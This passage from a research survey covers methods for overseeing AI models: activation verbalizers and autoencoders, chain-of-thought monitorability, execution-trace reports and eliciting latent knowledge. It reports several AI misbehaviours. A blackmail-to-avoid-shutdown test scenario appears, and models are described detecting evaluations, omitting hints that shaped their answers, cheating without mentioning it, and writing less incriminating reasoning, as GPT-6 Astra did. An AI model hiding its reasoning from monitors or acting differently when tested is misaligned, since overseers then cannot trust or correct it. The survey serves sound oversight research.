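When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model at a different layer.

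One weakness is that the word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect.

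Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that it might instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and that editing it might still have the same effect. The original behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

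### Testing for suspicions that the model does not state

Overseers learn less from a safety test if the model realises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. One test examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, after the model discovers that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

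Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken such a belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They took activations at 50 random tokens in each response and had a language model judge the descriptions. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test or evaluation.

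| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% in real coding sessions |
| Added or subtracted a vector for "this is a test" inside the model | Up when added, down when subtracted | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrote test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be noise |

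The vector in the second row is the difference between the model's activations on two matching prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested.

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The 4% for coding sessions was two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were reasonable.

The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparisons. Anthropic's summary is less careful, stating that, according to the autoencoder, Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark.

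Šekrst and Geld object that the three experiments do not show that the model holds a belief. An activation that represents artificial-looking prompts, or the typical format of a benchmark, would also differ between tests and real use and would also weaken as prompts become more realistic. The objection is strong against the first and third experiments but weaker against the second, because that vector came from an explicit statement about testing. But if the activations given to the verbalizer still contained the added vector, its output may only have reflected what the researchers had put in.

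Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder to asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested, because a model answering that question can reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached before. The model may also lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might serve the same purpose, and a probe would take far less compute.

### Descriptions that restate the input

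*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether verbalizers only restate the input by comparing two of them with a language model that is given the original text but no activations. All three answer simple questions, such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizers are Patchscopes, which uses a language model without special training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the method that activation oracles extend.

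| Inspected model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

On average, reading the activations was no better than reading the text. The researchers also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then gave the recovered text to a language model, which answered most of the questions about as accurately as LIT did. A verbalizer could therefore do well on such questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

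To distinguish information in the inspected model from information in the verbalizer, the researchers invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the inspected model on these facts. LIT identified the country 72% of the time when the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the person's name, and 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the attributes. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on everything.

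The reverse experiment is more worrying for an overseer. The two verbalizers had learned facts about the made-up people and the inspected model had not, so a faithful verbalizer should have found nothing to report. Yet they gave the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were right by luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but all of them attributed to the model a fact it had not learned.

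Karvonen and colleagues designed some of their tests in response to this work. They built their own version of the invented people, with shuffled attributes, and gave the inspected model only a name. Their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models answered about 5% correctly. Oracles can therefore sometimes recover knowledge that is in the model but not in the text. The secret words are further evidence of this, since they never appeared in the input either. However, about six in seven of the oracles' answers for the open models were wrong, so an overseer could not rely on any single answer.

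The objection also applies to natural language autoencoders. Audrey Anurin found that autoencoders for open models largely summarise the input (reported in Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). One piece of evidence is that the reconstructor for one model can use descriptions written by the verbalizer for another, with a loss of accuracy equivalent to undoing 20% to 60% of the improvement after the warm start. If the descriptions were mainly about one model's private processing, they should be much less useful for rebuilding another model's activations.

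Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated part of this. They report that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but point out that a verbalizer cannot copy every text in full, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. It could still summarise them, however. They also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests. Their better evidence comes from cases where the text could not have supplied the answer. For example, when a model had a hidden motive, the descriptions sometimes named that motive even though the conversation did not mention it.

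A fair test would change the model's internal state while holding the transcript constant. Denamganaï proposes doing this by adding a vector to the activations. Anyone who reads only the transcript could then do no better than chance, so a verbalizer that did better would have to be using the activations.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even if a description draws on the activation, training rewards it only for helping the reconstructor produce the right vector. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right vector. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed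 the reconstructed vector.

Denamganaï measured the size of this effect in an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test used the reconstructor to turn several candidate descriptions into vectors, then ranked them by how close they came to the true activation. The correct description ranked higher than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the correct description with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the correct description ranked higher only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%, so this result is compatible with chance.

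The geometry explains why. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough for angles of this size, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for a false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Training would therefore penalize a verbalizer more for rewording a true description than for getting one detail wrong.

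Denamganaï's result calls for caution because the paper is a draft about one small model, read at a single token in each conversation. All the false claims concerned the input, so the result does not directly apply to claims about what a model intends. A human monitor might also do better than the reconstructor, although Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor sets an upper limit because it has access to the true activation. The "correct" candidate was the verbalizer's own description, so a person who had that description could pick it out by matching the words. The experiment is better evidence about the training than about human readers, since it shows that the reconstruction score hardly rewards the verbalizer for getting an individual detail right.

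A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner changed the guesses used for the warm start. When all the guesses were implausible, the finished autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A language model judged only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's statements plausible, down from 21% before reconstruction training. These judgements may be too harsh, and they concern a much smaller model than Anthropic's. But if two autoencoders can reconstruct activations almost equally well while one of them writes almost nothing plausible, a high FVE is very weak evidence that a description is true.

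Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the topic did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score tracks how close claims are to the topic, and that true claims do well because they tend to be close. This would also explain why themes are more reliable than details, and why the rate of false claims did not fall during training.

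The Anthropic researchers defend their method mainly by saying that they use descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. This worked for the Russian answers and the rigged tool. Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice is least useful where overseers need it most. Anyone can search the training data for badly translated questions, but there may be no independent way to check a claim about a model's hidden goal or unstated belief. An inspector can still test whether the model behaves as the description implies. For example, if the description mentions a plan to deceive a grader, the inspector can remove the grader and see whether the model acts differently.

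### Possible repairs

Training a verbalizer on a wider range of tasks helps somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did best after training on all three tasks in ten of 12 combinations of model and test. When the number of training examples was held at 400,000, the more varied set did better on most measures. More varied training improves accuracy but doesn't train the oracle to indicate when it lacks the answer.

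For autoencoders, Denamganaï suggests adding a training reward for the verbalizer and reconstructor when they distinguish a true description from a copy edited to contain one false claim. A language model can make these edits, so nobody would need to label activations by hand. But the method assumes that the original description is true, and often it isn't. Training on false descriptions labeled as true could reinforce the fabrications.

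A less demanding option is to improve the scoring and leave the autoencoder as it is. Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to separate original descriptions from versions with cosmetic changes. The probe scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, while the usual measure of closeness scored 0.53. The output therefore contains information that the usual measure does not capture. Denamganaï has not yet tried the probe on descriptions with false claims, which is the case that matters to an overseer.

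Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried combining the two designs by training their autoencoder's verbalizer to answer questions. It did better than a model with no earlier training in reading activations. But first training a model to reproduce the tokens that came before an activation was simpler, took less computing power, and often worked just as well. More reconstruction training did not reliably improve the verbalizer's answers, and the warm-start version sometimes did best.

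### The cost of a description

Training the autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not including the warm start. This training raised the autoencoder's FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An inspector needs a separate autoencoder for each layer of interest, and the choice of layer can determine what the descriptions reveal. In the model with a hidden motive, an autoencoder just before the middle layer produced descriptions that named the motive, while descriptions from one at a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting behaviour.

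Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens of text for each activation. A verbalizer with 27 billion parameters needs about 27 trillion operations to do this, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The linear probe from the previous section needed 377,000 operations per token on a model of the same size, about 70 million times fewer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the descriptions would total about five million tokens.

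Descriptions also take time to read. One of 500 tokens is roughly 375 words, or a minute and a half for a fast reader. The 50 descriptions used to check one transcript for evaluation awareness would take more than an hour, so the researchers had a language model read them. The overseer then relies on both the model that writes the descriptions, which may invent details, and the model that reads them, which may misjudge those details. An oracle's answer can be a single word, which is quicker to read and to check in bulk, but the overseer has to know what to ask.

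## Using the agent's own written reasoning

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. A warehouse robot controlled by such a model might write, "The parcel is in bay 5. Bay 5 is on the right, so I'll take the right-hand aisle." The agent writes this text anyway, so an inspector can get it with almost no extra work, without training a verbalizer or labeling features.

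The agent also reads its written reasoning back and uses it. A verbalizer can describe an activation wrongly without changing what the agent does, but if the robot writes "bay 6" by mistake, it may well drive to bay 6.

### Why part of the computation passes through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a Transformer moves up through the layers and across to later tokens. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A model with 50 layers that writes nothing can therefore carry out at most 50 layers of computation in sequence, however long its prompt. If it writes 100 tokens first, the sequence can be about 5,000 layers long.

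A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits of information, while the activation behind it consists of thousands of numbers. On a hard enough task, the model has to use its text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language.

A model may reason in text because it needs to (*necessity*) or because it tends to (*propensity*). On a hard task, the model needs the text to compute its answer. On an easy one, it could answer without the text, so the computation may happen elsewhere. Both kinds of text can help an overseer, but a model can more easily leave something out of text it doesn't need.

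### Deleting and altering steps

An inspector can test whether an agent uses a sentence in its written reasoning by editing that sentence. The agent reads the text itself, so the inspector doesn't have to convert the edit back into an internal representation. Suppose a robot's reasoning names bay 5, which is down the right-hand aisle. The inspector replaces "bay 5" with "bay 3", which is down the left-hand aisle, deletes the text that follows, and lets the model continue. If the robot now turns left, it was using the sentence to choose its route. If it still turns right, the sentence may only have accompanied the computation that chose the route.

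The second result may also have occurred because the model detected the mistake or took the correct bay from its original instructions, so the inspector should alter a step whose content the model cannot look up. Deleting steps is also useful. If the robot chooses the same aisle with no written reasoning, it didn't need the text for that choice.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like these in 2023 and found that the models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. An inspector therefore can't assume that a result from one kind of task holds for another.

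### How often models mention a hint

These tests show whether an agent uses its written reasoning, but they don't detect influences that the agent left out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. They then looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

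*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much higher figures for models with publicly available weights. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 88% of cases but in the final answer in only 33%, so an inspector who read only the answers would have missed most of these mentions. But the paper tested different models from Anthropic's, and it detected mentions by searching for keywords from the hint, so a model that wrote "the professor says C, but I'll check" and then claimed to have reached C independently could count as mentioning it.

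Korbak and colleagues point out that such studies mostly use simple questions and do not separate whether a model needs to reason in text from whether it tends to. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning does not need to write the hint down. The low rates at which models mention hints are therefore weak evidence about long, difficult tasks.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

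In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of tests. *Monitorability* is how well an inspector can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. In each test, a model performs a task and a *monitor*, here a second language model, answers a question about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced its answer.
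- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask about something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

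Intervention tests need a correction, because some answers would have been the same without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with a score taken from another set of tests. Suppose a model solves 40% of its attempts at a problem without a hint and 80% with one. Then at least half of its successes with the hint, $(0.8-0.4)/0.8 = 0.5$, depend on it. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30% of all successes with the hint, the score is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The formula does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that always reported the hint's influence would get the maximum score of 1.

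In the OpenAI tests, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors did much better with access to the reasoning than with the actions alone. A log of actions may not show whether a mistake was careless or deliberate.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler check that only requires prompting a capable language model to rate the text's *legibility* (how easily a reader can follow it) and *coverage* (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). These ratings can reveal gaps in an argument, but a complete and readable argument can still differ from the reasoning the agent used.

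### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The company stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but the system card also reports a decrease in monitorability without such instructions.

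In those ordinary tests, the result depended on what the monitor could see:

| Monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but not in two others. One of those two tested whether a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so an inspector would have found nothing missing from the argument.

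The higher scores for actions are only partly encouraging. In some environments, Astra's final answers acknowledged the intervention more often, but in another, Astra scored higher only because it hid a violation less well than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Astra also needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. When OpenAI turned off its written reasoning, it could do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers.

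OpenAI also measures *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Text that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. OpenAI did not find that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the necessity argument still holds for the hardest tasks.

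### Which internal states a model can put into words

Even a model with no tendency to hide anything can write down only what it has available in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal states meet this condition, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed the *Jacobian lens*, which measures how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

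$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts, even if the model never writes them in this one.

In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting, so no one reading its text could have seen that it had done the calculation.

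Each word in the lens has its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in this space accounted for at most 10% of its variance. To test whether that small part is special, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the J-space part of its internal representation or the remainder for the corresponding part of a different item's representation, at equal strength.

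| What they swapped | New item among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder, about 93% of the representation's variance | 5% |

Also blocking the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers reduced the remainder's effect to zero. This suggests that a model can report a concept only if the concept reaches the J-space, a small part of the model's activations.

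In another experiment, the model read a passage about past events. When it had to predict the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same passage. The model used the information in both cases, but the information was available to report only when the task required it. A chain of thought can therefore omit something that influenced the answer without any attempt to conceal it.

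The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because the researchers built it from effects on the model's words, it was bound to find directions that influence what the model reports. Other tests provide evidence that the J-space does more than this. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but did worse on more complex reasoning.

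The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares a small selection of its information with many separate processes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no clearly separate input processors and lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with a researcher on the project, while the original report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* argues that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experience. An inspector can use the finding about what a model can report without settling that question.

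### Pressures on written reasoning

Developers can make a chain of thought less informative without intending to. The most direct way is to reward or penalise its content during training. If training penalises any mention of cheating but still rewards the cheating itself, a model can improve its score by cheating without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues also warn that training the final answers to look good may indirectly change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A penalty on length may remove steps that a monitor needs.

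Avoiding direct pressure may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning, yet controllability rose during training. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied OpenAI's models further and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can do more without written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

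The design change that has caused the most concern is *looping*, in which a model runs an activation through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model with 50 layers that makes four passes can do 200 layers of computation between one token and the next. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently made a change of this kind, allowing models to think for longer before each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes did not cause Astra's higher controllability, but this does not show how much they contributed to its ability to work without text.

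Some experimental models pass an activation back to the first layer in place of a written token. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as many as a token. Such a model might not need to write down any of its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might then have to train another model to translate the reasoning into text. That second model would be a verbalizer, so it could fabricate parts of its translation.

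A new design does not always make monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies OpenAI's public tests to a model that drafts many tokens at once and then refines them. The model was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding ordinary model, despite its shorter chains of thought. The comparison did not cover misbehaviour because the new model never misbehaved in the only public test for it.

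### The case for keeping reasoning in text, and its cost

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that developers measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. For example, a developer could return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. Their main argument is that models that exploit flaws in their tests often write openly that they are doing so, and that no other method yet gives overseers such direct access to an agent's reasoning with so little effort.

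They do not want developers to preserve the format unconditionally, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, and that benefit could outweigh a small loss of monitorability. They also warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

Reading the text takes few resources, but keeping the reasoning in text can take a lot of computing power. The Russian business publication Инк, covering OpenAI's research, reports that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters solves a problem in 500 tokens and one with 8 billion needs 6,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the larger model uses 70 trillion operations and the smaller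 one 96 trillion, or 37% more. The smaller model also has to write 12 times as many tokens one after another, so the user may wait longer.

A company that accepts this trade-off alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. This is one reason Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training, but the system card does not specify the limit.

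### Turning a long log into a readable report

Reasoning in text is useful only if someone reads it. An agent's *execution trace*, the log of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs, can exceed 250,000 tokens. A person reading 250 words per minute would need more than 12 hours to finish a trace of that length. A language model can summarise the trace, but the summary is a further translation and can add errors of its own.

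Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compare free summaries with a structured method:

1. A language model divides the user's goal into requirements that an inspector can check separately.
2. For each step in the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and what evidence supports them. Every proposal must point to an entry in the log.
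3. Ordinary program code rejects proposals with missing or unsuitable pointers and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
4. A language model writes a narrative from the resulting report, without using the original log.

The report separates evidence in the agent's own text from evidence that tools returned. If the warehouse robot has to make sure that an aisle is clear before it drives in, the possible labels include:

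| Robot acts as if the aisle is clear | Its own text supports this | A sensor reading supports this | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |

Vineis and colleagues do not count "self grounded" as a mismatch. An overseer might want to, because a robot that has only written "the aisle is clear" has given no independent evidence that the aisle is clear.

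The researchers tested the method on 548 traces from agents that answered questions, mostly with tools such as web search. For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference report. The structured method reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries on average. A language model that filled in the same form in one go reproduced 6.1%, and 74% of its reports scored zero.

The measure counts a whole entry as an error if one detail is wrong, which exaggerates the difference for a reader. People still gave a positive overall rating to 55% of the narratives based on the poor reports, compared with 97% for the structured method and 31% when a language model summarised the log directly. Raters considered 73% of these direct summaries reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the log, so a summary that seems thorough may not be accurate.

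Another language model, used to check the narratives, caught only 11 of the 33 that people had rated poor overall. But when it compared narratives with the structured reports, it flagged 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the original log. Structured reports may therefore be most useful for checking other summaries.

In all the tests, the same small language model wrote the reports, and the agents only answered questions. The method scored lowest, at 64.4%, on traces that consisted mainly of an agent's own reasoning. It cannot recover anything the log omits, such as a hint that changed the agent's answer but that the agent never mentioned.

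## Telling a faithful translator from one that repeats the overseer's beliefs

Linear probes and activation oracles learn from questions whose answers people already know. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how such a translator answers questions that people can't. It may have learned to report what the agent represents, or only to predict what a person would say.

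*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and an AI system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the video would still look good. The network must represent the interference somehow to predict what the camera shows afterwards. The overseer wants to ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer based on that representation rather than on the video.

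Suppose people watch videos and answer this question, and an engineer trains a translator on their answers. Training could produce either of two translators:

- A *faithful translator* finds the network's own representation of where the diamond is and converts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

A faithful translator and a human simulator, which repeats what the overseer believes, give the same answers whenever the overseer is right. But suppose a thief has replaced the camera's picture with a convincing recording. Asked whether the stolen item is still there, the faithful translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

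### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong because the diamond is a good fake, although the network correctly represents it as fake. The human simulator reproduces every label, including the mistakes, and scores 1,000. The faithful translator gives the true answer every time and scores 980. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. Testing both on new videos labelled by the same people would not help, because those people would make the same kinds of mistake.

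Christiano and colleagues think that overseers can probably deal with labelling errors. People could skip any video they are unsure about, a second AI system could point out how a label might be wrong, and engineers could recheck the few labels that influence the translator most. But the tolerable error rate may be very low. If a translator needs 10,000 examples, it should be well below one in 10,000.

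If people correct all 20 mistakes in the labels, both translators score 1,000, and the result depends on which one is easier to reach by training. Most of the 2021 report is about how to break this tie. Training by reconstruction, as in natural language autoencoders, needs no human labels but hardly rewards accurate details.

### When the faithful translator is the more complicated one

The faithful translator might seem simpler, since it needs only a dictionary from the network's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason about the world. An engineer could therefore penalize complexity during training.

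The trouble is that the dictionary may grow with the distance between the two sets of concepts, while the simulator only has to be as complicated as the human. Suppose each translator loses one point for every 1,000 parameters:

| Network's concepts | Translator | Labels matched | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to human ones | Faithful | 980 | 10,000 | 970 |
| Close to human ones | Simulator | 1,000 | 50,000 | 950 |
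| Far from human ones | Faithful | 980 | 200,000 | 780 |
| Far from human ones | Simulator | 1,000 | 50,000 | 950 |

The penalty selects the faithful translator in the first case, despite the 20 wrong labels. It selects the simulator in the second case, and would do so even if every label were correct.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the argument with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. Their imagined network tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. A faithful translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, but a simulator needs only people's rules about how objects behave. For larger objects, the patterns would grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules would presumably grow more slowly, so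 at some size the faithful translator would become the longer program.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer any question, while the faithful translator can reuse the network's existing computation. But if the network's model has $10^{13}$ variables, looking up an answer may mean combining a large number of them, and the human reasoning needed for the training videos may be fairly easy, so the simulator might still be faster. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a carefully chosen set of videos could make simulation slower than faithful translation.

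"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any proposal that fails in even one conceivable case, because the goal is a method that will still work for much more capable systems. Its counterexamples therefore show that a method can select the wrong translator, not that it usually will.

### Concepts that do not match

An agent can face the same problem with its own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and then the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

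De Blanc works through a smaller case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searches for two tables of probabilities, one that converts new positions into old ones and one that converts them back, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. This needs no human labels. The best table from ten runs was roughly:

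| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal survives because the right end of one corridor corresponds to the right end of the other. Translating position 5 into the old model and back gives position 5 again, but position 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time. An overseer who thinks in terms of four positions could therefore rely on answers about the ends but not the middle. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

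*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes when a translation exists. It defines a *linear ontology translation* as a linear map that turns one model's features into another's. If the warehouse robot stores a 1 for the parcel's bay and a 0 for each of the others, adding the first four numbers gives the human feature "on the left". If the robot instead stores the side as two binary digits that a reader has to compare, as in the earlier example, no linear map recovers the side.

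Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be a function of another's. Their theorems tolerate small departures from those conditions but assume that both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. The vault's owner is worried because the network predicts things that people cannot, so the guarantee may not extend to the concepts that matter most in that case.

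### Whether limits on actions can replace translation

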